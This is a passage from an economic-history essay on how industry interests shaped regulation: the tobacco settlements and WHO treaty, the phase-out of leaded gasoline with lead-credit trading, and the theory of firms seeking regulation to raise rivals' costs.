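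Doron adds that the ban protected the six largest companies, which had over 99% of the market, because a new brand could hardly become known nationally without television. In 1968, a brokerage firm had predicted that a ban would raise earnings per share by about 25% at R.J. Reynolds and over 60% at two smaller companies. Total cigarette sales rose an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban.

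This last figure makes the ban look worse than it was. Doron measures the earlier decline per person but the later rise in total sales. Because the population was growing, consumption per person rose by less than 2.5% a year, and economists still disagree about whether the ban caused any of the rise. The argument also relies on the industry's claim that advertising only shifts smokers between brands. *Regulatory Efforts*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 2000 report, reviewed the evidence and found that total tobacco consumption tends to rise with advertising.

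Qi (2011), who had access to company data that litigation had made public, found in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* that the savings did not last either. Advertising spending fell sharply at first, but passed its old level within five years as the companies moved to other media. Doron thought it had stayed lower for at least five years. There is therefore a stronger case that the companies gained from the loss of the free anti-smoking messages than from the money they saved.

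Congress acted over the industry's determined opposition at least once before the end of the 1990s. It banned smoking on flights of two hours or less in 1988 and six hours or less in 1989. Glantz and colleagues call the airline bans the one unequivocal public health victory over tobacco in Congress.

### How the states got around the smoker's choice

Smokers and their families had been suing the companies since 1954, and for about four decades the companies paid them nothing in damages. The companies spent far more on lawyers than any smoker could. They also argued that the plaintiff had known the risk and chosen to smoke, which persuaded many jurors.

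*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) cites a Tobacco Institute memo warning that the industry could not defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. In 1994 an anonymous source sent Glantz about 4,000 pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest US cigarette company. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that nicotine was addictive. Other documents and whistleblowers described how companies controlled nicotine levels. Also in 1994, seven tobacco chief executives swore before Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

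Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, and most other states followed. They sought to recover what they had spent on sick smokers through Medicaid, the health program for poor Americans that states and the federal government pay for jointly. The states argued, roughly, that the companies had deceived the public and sold a product that made people ill. They said this conduct had cost them money because the law required them to pay for poor patients' treatment, and that they, unlike the smokers, had not chosen to take the risk.

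For this to work, the state had to sue over its own loss. When an insurer sues on behalf of a patient, any defense that works against the patient usually works against the insurer too, so the companies could have argued that each patient had accepted the risk. In 1994, Florida's legislature barred such defenses in the state's suit. States could also prove their losses in these suits with statistics covering thousands of patients, without showing what had caused each person's cancer.

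The companies replied that the states had lost nothing overall, because smokers pay cigarette taxes and many die before they can collect years of pensions and nursing care. This was a serious argument about state budgets, though an unattractive one to put to a jury. The states' legal theory was also uncertain. Federal appeals courts later threw out similar suits by union health funds, ruling that the funds' losses were too indirect. No jury decided whether the states were right, because every state settled first.

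The suits made states the plaintiffs instead of individual smokers, which in Olson's terms turned a diffuse loss into a concentrated one. A single smoker's medical bills might come to tens of thousands of dollars, while a state's share of the cost of treating all its poor smokers could reach hundreds of millions. Many states also hired private lawyers who would be paid only if they won, so the states could sue without spending much.

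### From a failed national deal to the Master Settlement Agreement

By 1997 the companies wanted to end the lawsuits, and Liggett, the smallest major company, had already settled with several states. On June 20, a group of state attorneys general announced a proposal under which the industry would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years. It would also accept Food and Drug Administration regulation, stronger warnings, limits on advertising, and penalties if teenage smoking did not fall. In return, the states would drop their suits, and the companies would gain protection from many future ones.

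Only Congress could limit the rights of people who had not yet sued. Public health groups were divided, since some thought protection from lawsuits was worth more to the industry than everything it was giving up. A Senate bill, S. 1415, made the companies pay more and dropped much of the protection. The companies had supported the original deal, but they campaigned against the bill. The Senate rejected it in June 1998, almost a year after the deal was announced.

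Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had meanwhile settled separately. Minnesota settled only when its trial was nearly over, after it had forced the release of thousands of incriminating documents. The Surgeon General concluded that, as of September 1998, such settlements had done more to regulate tobacco than anything Congress or the Food and Drug Administration had attempted.

On November 23, 1998, the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The agreement did not need an act of Congress, because it settled only the states' own claims and left smokers free to sue. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying as long as they sell cigarettes. The often-quoted total of $246 billion includes the four earlier settlements.

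The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and most event sponsorship, and agreed not to aim advertising at young people. They paid for a new foundation to run anti-smoking campaigns and opened more of their documents to the public. The agreement gave the Food and Drug Administration no authority and set no penalties for failing to reduce teenage smoking. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls it a "much watered-down" version of the deal that had failed in the Senate.

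One of the two financial terms that mattered most for the industry ties each company's payment to how many cigarettes it sells. If the states had imposed a fixed sum instead, shareholders would have borne most of it, because a company that owes the same amount whatever it sells has no new reason to change its prices. A charge on each pack raises every company's costs at once, so they can all raise prices with little fear that a major competitor will undercut them.

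Companies that did not sign threatened this arrangement because they could sell more cheaply. The agreement therefore encouraged states to pass laws requiring these companies to put money in escrow for future lawsuits, roughly as much per pack as the signers were paying. A state that failed to enforce its law risked losing part of its payments if the signers lost market share, so each state had a financial reason to protect the companies it had sued.

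### What the settlement did

Prices rose almost at once. According to *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004), the settlements cost the companies about 40 cents a pack in 1999. The average price went up by 73 cents that year, or 64 cents after discounts.

Sloan and colleagues compared the industry's performance from 1999 to 2002 with the years from 1990 to 1998. Their main results were these:

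| | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $100 invested in tobacco shares | $198 (1990 to 1998) | $162 (1999 to 2002) |
| Value of $100 invested in similar industries | $223 (1990 to 1998) | $112 (1999 to 2002) |
| Cigarettes sold in the US | 452 billion (1998) | 408 billion (1999), 390 billion (2002) |
| Advertising and promotion, in 2002 dollars | $7.4 billion (1998) | $11.4 billion (2001) |

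Tobacco shares had lagged behind similar industries before the agreement but outperformed them over the next four years, while a $100 investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, shrank to $73. Profits from US sales were above their earlier trend but not significantly different from the average for 1990 to 1998. The four original signers lost market share to makers of discount brands, despite the escrow rules. Almost all the growth in marketing came from coupons and promotions, which act as price cuts, while other advertising kept declining at about its old rate. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* reports that price discounts made up 93% of the industry's marketing budget by 2019.

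Sloan and colleagues concluded that the agreement "did no major harm to the companies" and may have made them more valuable by removing uncertainty about the states' lawsuits. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the suits. Investors also tend to prefer companies with steady sales when the stock market is falling, as it was from 2000 to 2002. The comparison with food, beer and similar industries only partly solves that problem.

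Snyder (2007) reports the much harsher view of the economist Jeremy Bulow, that the agreement preserved the companies' profits and made smokers pay for it. Bulow estimates that it allowed the companies to raise prices by $2 a carton, or 20 cents a pack, beyond the cost of the payments and higher taxes. That was about what the cigarettes cost to make, and at the 1999 sales volume it would come to about $4 billion a year. The states' lawyers received fees that continued at $500 million a year, and smokers in some states paid over $100 million a year more than their states got back.

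Bulow also argues that the states had little choice. Most had taken no part in the negotiations and had about a week to decide. Because the companies would raise prices nationwide, smokers in a state that refused would have paid for the settlement while the state received nothing. He would have preferred an ordinary cigarette tax, which could have raised the same money without legal fees or special treatment for the largest companies.

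That would have been a better policy, but the states might not have been able to get it. Congress had just rejected a bill that would have raised cigarette prices substantially, and many state legislatures had kept their tobacco taxes low for years. Sloan and colleagues think talks might have stalled if the states had insisted on a fixed sum, and the states could then have lost at trial.

The higher prices did reduce smoking, regardless of who kept the money. Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, used survey data from 1990 to 2002 and found that the settlements reduced smoking mainly by raising prices. Snyder estimates that the agreement reduced smoking by about 4%. That is much smaller than the 10% drop in cigarette sales in 1999, some of which would have happened anyway.

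The settlement money might have reduced smoking further. State governors told Congress in 1999 that they would spend "a significant portion" of it on health care, education, children and programs to help smokers quit, according to *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004). But the agreement did not require them to, and some states sold bonds against future payments to spend the money on other things. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* finds that the "truth" campaign, launched with settlement money, saved society more than it cost, while states continued to underfund their own prevention programs.

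The documents may have done the industry more lasting damage than the payments. The US government used them in a 1999 lawsuit under a racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009, citing "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity". But the companies did not have to give up their past profits, and they continued to sell cigarettes.

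### The WHO treaty

The American settlements did not cover sales abroad, where most smokers lived. In 1993 Ruth Roemer, a public health lawyer, and the legal scholar Allyn Taylor began arguing for a tobacco treaty under the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO had been able to sponsor treaties since 1948 but had never done so. Its member states endorsed the idea in 1996, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, made it a priority when she became head of the WHO in 1998. In 2000, an expert committee she had appointed used the newly public documents to show that cigarette companies had secretly worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programs.

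Formal negotiations began later that year. Many African and Southeast Asian governments pressed for strict rules, while the United States, Germany and Japan, which had large cigarette industries, generally wanted weaker ones. The WHO's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. More than 180 parties have joined. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

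The treaty commits its members to put large health warnings on packs within three years of joining and to ban tobacco advertising within five, as far as their constitutions allow. It also calls for smoke-free public places and encourages higher taxes. It sets no penalties for governments that fail to comply.

Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise them to meet with companies only when necessary, to make those meetings public, and to keep industry employees off any committee that sets tobacco policy. The rule responds to cases like the Tobacco Working Group, which the US National Cancer Institute set up in 1968 with industry scientists among its members. Judge Kessler found that the companies had used the group to track the government's plans and obstruct research on the health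 effects of cigarettes. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, with Philip Morris's support, it reserved three nonvoting seats on an advisory committee for manufacturers and growers. Glantz and colleagues called this a violation of Article 5.3, though the United States has not ratified the treaty and so is not bound by it.

Researchers disagree about how much the treaty has reduced smoking. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on Global Cigarette Consumption*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) examined 71 countries that accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarettes. They projected trends from before 2003 and compared the projections with actual consumption through 2015. Global consumption per adult had already been falling, and they found no significant change in the rate of decline after the treaty. Yearly consumption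 per adult fell more than 1,000 cigarettes below the projection in high-income countries but rose more than 500 above it in low- and middle-income countries.

The weakness of this design is that governments only adopted the text in 2003, and many passed strong laws much later or never did. Shannon Gravely and colleagues (2017) instead studied the policies 126 countries put in place between 2007 and 2014. Each additional measure at the highest level, such as a complete advertising ban, was associated with a fall in smoking rates of about 1.6 percentage points. In *Reductions in Smoking Due to Ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control in 171 Countries*, Guillermo Paraje and colleagues (2024) used differences in when countries joined to estimate that ratification led to about 24 million fewer young smokers over a decade.

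These results can all be true, since a country's average consumption may hold steady while fewer young people start. But governments choose when to join and which laws to pass, and smoking may have been about to fall anyway in the countries that acted early. There is strong evidence that high taxes and advertising bans reduce smoking, but it is much less certain how many governments adopted them because of the treaty.

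The WHO reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of the world's people were covered by at least one of its recommended tobacco-control measures at full strength, up from about 1 billion people in 2007. Only Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Turkey had adopted the full set, and 40 countries had not fully adopted any. The WHO estimated that the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, despite population growth.

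The industry still takes part in making tobacco policy in many countries. The 2025 edition of the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which tobacco control groups compile, covered 100 countries and reported that interference was growing. These groups also lobby the governments they score, so their rankings are best read as informed complaints. Before the treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2025, its secretariat warned them that the industry was trying to influence the talks. Companies now often present themselves as partners in helping smokers switch to vapes and nicotine pouches, which makes it harder for governments to decide whom Article 5.3 should exclude. The United States had no vote in Geneva, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

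## Leaded gasoline: how one industry turned against another

The sellers of leaded gasoline faced opponents who needed the product gone, whereas the states that sued the tobacco companies ended up with a financial interest in cigarette sales. In 1970 the American car industry, which had helped create leaded gasoline, began asking for fuel without lead. In 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to relax the government's lead limits, several of the largest oil refiners defended them.

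### What lead did and who profited

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. If some of the mixture burns too early, the engine makes a metallic knocking sound and may be damaged. Octane measures how well a fuel resists knocking. High-octane fuel lets engineers build engines that compress the mixture more and get more power from each gallon.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol was another option. Two months earlier, according to a history of leaded gasoline in The Nation, Midgley had used fuel that was 30% alcohol to drive to an engineering conference, where he said alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". Refiners could also make better gasoline by processing it further, but that required expensive equipment,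 and lead was cheap.

GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon) owned the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the lead additive. The chemical company Du Pont manufactured it, and by 1920 the du Pont family controlled more than 35% of GM's shares. GM therefore earned money from both the additive and the powerful cars that needed it. Refiners, meanwhile, avoided buying new equipment.

Health warnings came early. Workers died making the additive in 1924, and the next year the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a government conference that lead poisoning would develop slowly and unnoticed. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes his prediction, which proved correct, that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognized the danger. For about four decades, the companies that sold the additive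 paid for nearly all the research on its health effects. They also falsely claimed that nothing could replace it, as Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes.

In 1962 GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to Albemarle Paper, a Virginia company that then took the Ethyl name. After the sale, GM would no longer lose additive profits if lead disappeared, though it kept designing cars for leaded fuel for most of the 1960s. The new owner would lose a great deal. By 1970, lead additives brought in about 40% of Ethyl's $509 million in annual sales, and Ethyl and Du Pont together had about 80% of the market.

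### Why carmakers wanted unleaded fuel

A catalytic converter passes exhaust over a metal coating that helps turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead covers the coating and stops it from working. *Who foots the tab for lead-free gas?* (*Business Week*, February 1970) reported that leaded gasoline would make a converter ineffective within a few thousand miles. One manufacturer, Universal Oil Products, expected its converter to last 50,000 miles on unleaded fuel. None of the three largest carmakers yet admitted to having a practical converter, but each hoped to develop one before California's strict exhaust limits took effect in 1974. They had already been complaining that chemicals sold with the lead corroded engines and mufflers.

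Each industry wanted the other to go first. The carmakers asked refiners to remove the lead so they could build cleaner cars. Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, replied that it would sell lead-free gasoline in California the following year if enough cars there could run on it. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobbying group, estimated that making high-octane fuel without lead would require $4.2 billion of new equipment and add slightly more than 2 cents a gallon to operating costs. The president of Universal, which hoped to sell equipment to the refiners and converters to the carmakers, called such figures "self serving" and thought the increase could be less than 1 cent.

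The two industries could not easily negotiate a joint plan. The carmakers had just settled an antitrust case by agreeing not to exchange information about smog controls, and neither industry dared to make a formal agreement with the other. Both waited for California or the federal government to decide.

Drivers' choices were not going to settle the question of leaded gasoline. In October 1970, Newsweek Feature Service's *Cleaner Air* reported that unleaded gasoline cost 1 to 3 cents a gallon more and that its sales had stagnated. One Los Angeles station owner thought it was "probably evaporating faster than it's selling". Drivers who stayed with leaded fuel were free riding on the few who paid extra. Congress did not pass President Nixon's proposed tax of $4.25 a pound on lead additives, which would have raised the price of leaded fuel by about 2.3 cents a gallon and removed most of the price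 difference.

GM's president, Edward Cole, had already turned against leaded gasoline. Early in 1970 he said that GM knew "no way presently" to control the particles in exhaust, many of which were lead, if gasoline still contained lead. That year GM lowered the compression of its engines so that its 1971 models could run on unleaded fuel. Elliott Estes, who later succeeded Cole as president, recalled the decision in a tribute, *Edward Nicholas Cole*. The decision was a gamble on catalytic converters, which many people in the industry, including quite a few at GM, doubted would ever arrive.

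But Cole also fought the law that would make converters necessary. Senator Edmund Muskie's clean air bill required 1975 cars to emit 90% less than 1970 models. The Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970) reprints the letter Cole sent Muskie on September 17. He wrote that the goal "simply is not technologically possible" in the time allowed. He said the bill amounted to a 98% cut in hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and a 97.5% cut in carbon monoxide compared with 1960 cars. The bill would also make GM guarantee every car for 50,000 miles. He also told Muskie that meeting the bill's limit on particles "would depend absolutely on the availability of unleaded fuel".

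GM had reason to favor a rule against lead while opposing a 90% cut in emissions, because the rule would put much of the cost of cleaner air on refiners and the cut would put it on GM. Congress passed the 90% cuts anyway, in the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970. Catalytic converters proved the most practical way to meet them, and most American carmakers began installing converters in their 1975 models. GM had shown an interest in lead-free fuel before the law passed, but from the 1975 models on, it could not sell most of its cars unless drivers could buy unleaded gasoline wherever they went.

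### The 1973 rules and *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The same amendments let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "control or prohibit" any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". During the House debate, Representative Harley Staggers assured a colleague that this would let the government order lead out of gasoline for the first time, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*.

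The EPA issued two sets of rules in 1973. In January, to protect catalytic converters, it banned leaded gasoline in cars that had them and required many stations to sell at least one unleaded grade. "Many of the nation's oil companies" challenged these rules, Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote in the 1974 decision that largely upheld them. In November, to protect health, the EPA gave refiners five years to reduce the average lead content of all their gasoline to 0.5 grams a gallon. Leaded fuel had typically contained about 2.5 grams. The agency issued the November rules after an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, obtained a court order giving it 30 days to decide.

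Four makers of lead additives (Ethyl, Du Pont, PPG and Nalco) and a refiners' trade association sued over the health rules. No carmaker joined them. The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that the harm had to come from gasoline lead alone. Either requirement would have been very hard to meet, because people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source. In December 1974, a three-judge panel voted two to one to throw out the rules.

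The full court reversed that decision by five votes to four, in an opinion also written by Judge Wright. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) points out that a town may be "endangered" by a hurricane that never hits it. The EPA could therefore act on a significant risk, and could consider gasoline as one source of lead among several. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air and were the easiest source to control.

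The ruling made scientific doubt much less useful to the lead companies, which had argued, like the tobacco companies, that governments should wait for proof. After 1976, uncertainty about how much harm gasoline lead caused was no longer enough to stop the EPA from limiting it. If one more judge had voted the other way, the additive makers would have had the law they wanted, regardless of what the carmakers needed.

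The health rules still took effect slowly. The EPA delayed the 0.5-gram limit for large refineries until October 1980. In 1977 Congress gave small refineries until October 1982 and let the smallest use up to 2.65 grams a gallon in the meantime.

### How the refiners divided

Small refineries had good reason to want more time before the lead deadline. Many lacked the equipment to replace the octane that lead provided, and installing it cost them more per gallon than it cost large refineries. During the 1970s, federal controls on oil prices and supplies had favored small refineries, helping the number of American refineries grow from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981, as Newell and Rogers (2003) explain in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*. The Reagan administration ended those controls in 1981, just as the deadline was approaching.

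In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the lead limits. The additive makers argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway as drivers replaced old cars. Most refiners also supported relaxing the rules, and in February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on doing so, either for everyone or only for small refineries.

The EPA received hundreds of responses, many of them hostile. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control had strengthened the case that lead was harming children. By August the EPA had decided to tighten the limits, although it still proposed to let the smallest refineries use 2.5 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, compared with 1.1 for large ones. A spokesman for the Lead Industries Association, quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, said there was still "no scientific reason for not relaxing regulations".

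By this time some large refiners had changed sides. They had been meeting the 0.5-gram limit for nearly two years, and several had installed equipment that could remove more lead than the rules required. If the EPA relaxed the limits, that investment would lose much of its value. If it relaxed them only for small refineries, those competitors could keep making high-octane gasoline more cheaply. Newell and Rogers conclude that several large firms saw an advantage in keeping the rules and ending the exemptions. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, agrees that refiners who had already invested cared more about competing on equal terms than about deregulation. But he also thinks they were responding to the public, which firmly opposed relaxing the rules.

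On October 29, 1982, the EPA set a single limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline for refineries of every size. Large refineries had to comply within days and small ones by July 1983. Counting only leaded gasoline mattered as much as the number, because the old rule averaged lead over all the gasoline a refinery made, so a company that sold more unleaded fuel could put more lead in the rest. The EPA estimated that the new rule would reduce lead use in 1990 from 38.8 billion grams to 16.2 billion. The rule cost large refiners little at first. Slightly less than half of all gasoline was still leaded, so 1.1 grams per leaded gallon was close to the average they already met, 0.5 grams per gallon of all gasoline.

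Small refiners sued the EPA. In the D.C. Circuit case *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), Exxon, Texaco, Gulf and Sun defended the agency alongside two environmental groups and the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. Exxon had owned half of Ethyl until 1962. United Refining also supported the EPA. It no longer counted as small under the new definition, so it had lost its exemption and would gain if its rivals lost theirs. The court rejected a temporary limit that the EPA had set for small refineries without proper notice, but upheld the 1.1-gram limit.

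### Trading lead credits

The administration had promised small refiners relief but was about to impose the same lead limit on them as on Exxon. It resolved this conflict by letting a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference to one that used more, as long as the two together met the limit over each quarter.

Suppose a large refinery makes 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter and a small one makes 20 million. Cutting lead would cost the large refinery half a cent a gram and the small one 2 cents. They agree to trade credits at 0.8 cents a gram, a realistic price, since credits usually sold for less than 1 cent a gram under the 1.1-gram limit.

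| | Large refinery | Small refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Lead allowed at 1.1 grams per gallon | 110 million grams | 22 million grams |
| Lead used | 100 million grams | 32 million grams |
| Credits | Sells 10 million | Buys 10 million |
| Cost of cutting 10 million grams | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Payment for the credits | Receives $80,000 | Pays $80,000 |
| Gain from the trade | $30,000 | $120,000 |

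Together they use 132 million grams of lead in 120 million gallons, or 1.1 grams per gallon. They use the same amount of lead as if each had met the limit alone, but complying together costs $150,000 less.

The small refinery gains more from this trade than the large one, but it would have been better off with an exemption, which would have let it use the extra lead for free. In practice, most credits went from large refiners to small ones. The rules therefore let large refiners profit from an advantage they already had. They also gave small refiners a way to survive without persuading Congress to extend their exemption, though many of the smallest closed anyway.

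Trading grew from about 7% of the lead that refiners used in 1983 to more than half in 1987. The limit applied to lead per gallon, which left a loophole because anyone could create credits by adding alcohol to leaded gasoline. Mixing 10 gallons of alcohol into 90 gallons of gasoline containing 1.1 grams of lead per gallon made 100 gallons with 99 grams in total. The limit for 100 gallons was 110 grams, so the blender could sell 11 grams of credits without removing any lead. By 1986 about 600 blenders, mostly large service stations, were reporting to the EPA, compared with about 250 ordinary refineries, and the blenders' reports were full of errors.

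In 1985 the EPA tightened the limit much further, to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline on July 1 and 0.1 grams on January 1, 1986. To make this easier, it let refiners who cut lead early in 1985 save credits and use them through 1987. They saved credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead. With the tighter limits, the price of credits rose to between 2 and 5 cents a gram.

The agency left the last tenth of a gram because some older engines might need it to protect their valves. By the time the full ban took effect in 1996, almost no lead remained in American gasoline for cars.

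### Health evidence or commercial interest

Commercial interest alone would have removed most of the lead, but more slowly. New cars needed unleaded fuel to protect their converters, so lead use fell as drivers replaced old cars. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refiners accounted for about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead, and that the replacement of old cars accounted for the rest. With the limits, lead use fell by 1981 to a level that replacing cars alone would not have reached until about 1987.

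This may overstate the role of commercial interest. Drivers replaced old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel because Congress had required cleaner exhaust in response to public concern about smog. Health concerns were therefore behind both parts of the decline, though the health effects of lead itself were behind only one. The estimate also depends on new cars using the right fuel. An EPA survey in 1983 found leaded gasoline in about 15.5% of the vehicles that required unleaded, usually because leaded was cheaper.

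Health warnings about lead dated back to the 1920s but had achieved very little before 1970. Better evidence arrived partly because the switch to cars that ran on unleaded gasoline was reducing the total amount of lead in gasoline, which gave researchers a much larger change to study than they would otherwise have had. During this decline, a national survey in the late 1970s measured lead in the blood of a large sample of Americans. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's analysis of the final limits, showed that blood lead fell along with gasoline lead. Blood lead even rose each summer, when people drove more. The data suggested that about half the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s came from gasoline.

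This evidence probably had its greatest effect in 1985. Carmakers already had the unleaded fuel they needed and large refiners had won equal treatment, so neither obviously needed a limit of 0.1 grams. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that in 1986 the new limit would cost refiners $608 million and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. Most of the estimated benefits relied on preliminary research on blood pressure, but the rest came to $1.9 billion. Schwartz and colleagues also expected the limit to keep 172,000 children below the blood-lead level at which the CDC recommended follow-up testing. The White House budget office, which often resisted expensive rules, supported this one, and only the additive makers and small refineries remained opposed.

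The causes are harder to separate in 1982, because the CDC's evidence, the public protests and the large refiners' change of position all came within about a year. The EPA might have kept the limits without the refiners' help. But if the industry had stayed united, the administration would have had to choose between its public health officials and all its allies in the oil business.

The carmakers could turn against lead only because refiners had other ways to raise octane. Refiners replaced roughly 40% of the lost octane through isomerization, which rearranges molecules in the fuel. They replaced about another third with other additives and most of the rest with the kinds of equipment they already used. If nothing could have replaced lead, a ban would have made high-compression engines useless, and GM would probably have joined Ethyl in defending the additive.

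Removing lead from gasoline also took a powerful buyer that the product harmed. Millions of parents had a stronger reason than GM to want the lead gone, but they were a diffuse interest, and most did not know their children were at risk. GM was one of the largest companies in the world, and the 1970 law made leaded fuel a threat to its main business. The small planes that still burn leaded fuel have no catalytic converters to protect, so no manufacturer needs them to use unleaded fuel.

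The refiners would probably not have divided if compliance had cost them all the same. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that the larger and more technically advanced ones were more likely to install isomerization units. Even a small unit cost at least $2.6 million in 1986, which was minor for Exxon but not for a refinery already losing its federal protection. With equal costs per gallon, large refiners would have had no advantage to protect and could have accepted Reagan's offer with everyone else. The 1973 limits created some of this cost difference by making large refiners invest years before small ones.

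### The last seller

The additive business survived the American and European limits. By the late 1990s the main producer was Octel, whose main plant was at Ellesmere Port in England. According to The Nation, Octel and Ethyl accepted that their product would eventually disappear, but planned to sell it in poorer countries for as long as they could. Both used the profits to move into other businesses. In many of these poorer countries most cars had no catalytic converters, so the local car industry had much less reason to object to lead than GM had in 1970.

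Octel changed its name to Innospec in 2006. From 2000 to 2008, the company paid about $6.3 million in bribes to officials in Indonesia and Iraq and promised another $2.9 million, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse's *Enforcement Action Dataset*, which tracks prosecutions for foreign bribery. In return it won contracts that brought in $176.7 million in revenue and $60.1 million in profit, or about $6.50 in profit for every dollar of bribes paid or promised. Some of the Iraqi payments were kickbacks under the United Nations program that let Iraq sell oil to buy humanitarian supplies.

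Prosecutors described the bribes as a way to win contracts, and it is uncertain how much longer they kept lead in each country's fuel. But the buyers were state-owned refineries and oil companies, so persuading a few officials could keep a whole country buying the additive. The bribes in Indonesia continued until 2005, when the country no longer needed it.

In 2010 Innospec agreed to pay $40.2 million to American and British authorities, including $2.2 million for unrelated dealings with Cuba. American regulators had told it to repay $60.1 million in profits but waived all but $11.2 million because of the company's finances. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*, a British court later sent three former executives to prison, one for three years. An Indonesian court sentenced a former director of the state oil company to five years for taking $190,000.

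Britain banned leaded fuel for most cars in 2000, but the plant at Ellesmere Port went on making the additive for export. Sales of leaded gasoline for cars ended worldwide in 2021, when Algeria used up its stock. That was 25 years after the American ban and 96 years after Henderson's warning.

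## Companies that ask to be regulated: CFCs, cigarettes and AI

The large refiners that defended the lead limits in 1982 wanted to keep a rule they had already paid to meet. Some companies have gone further and asked for new rules. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported a treaty to limit them. Philip Morris supported a law for years that would let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes. Since 2023, the heads of several AI companies have asked governments to license or slow their work.

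A rule can cost a company money and still leave it better off. The rule may cost competitors more, or exempt products already on the market and make new ones hard to introduce. It may replace fifty state rules with one national rule. It may limit liability, as the 1965 warning label did when cigarette companies cited it in court. If the company owns a substitute, a ban on the old product creates customers for the substitute. Sometimes a rule lets every firm in an industry stop doing something that none would stop alone, as the ban on cigarette commercials may have done.

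### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even when its own costs rise too.

Suppose one large firm sells 100 million units of a product each year, and five small firms sell 10 million each. A unit costs the large firm $9 to make and the small firms $10. Competition among the small firms keeps the price at $10, where they break even. A new rule then requires every firm to spend $10 million a year on safety tests.

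| | Large firm | Each small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 million | 10 million |
| Cost per unit before the rule | $9.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost of testing per unit | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Cost per unit after the rule | $9.10 | $11.00 |
| Profit before, at a price of $10 | $100 million | $0 |
| Profit after, at a price of $11 | $190 million | $0 |

The small firms can survive only if the price rises to $11. If customers buy as much as before, they pay $150 million more a year, of which $60 million covers the tests and $90 million is extra profit for the large firm. Customers would probably buy less, but the large firm still gains as long as its sales fall by less than 45%.

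The details of the rule can reverse this result. If the rule exempted firms that sell fewer than 20 million units, the price would stay at $10 and the large firm's profit would fall to $90 million. A rule that benefits the large firm can also benefit the public. If the tests prevent $500 million worth of injuries a year, the public is much better off with them.

California passed a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot measure. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, industry groups tried to shape the bill rather than block it, and the state expected in its own analysis that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. The law still gave consumers new rights over their data.

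### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of the alliances behind such rules in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". His example was laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they want people to drink less, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor without competition for a day. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reason in public and quietly take the bootleggers' money, even if the two groups dislike each other and never meet.

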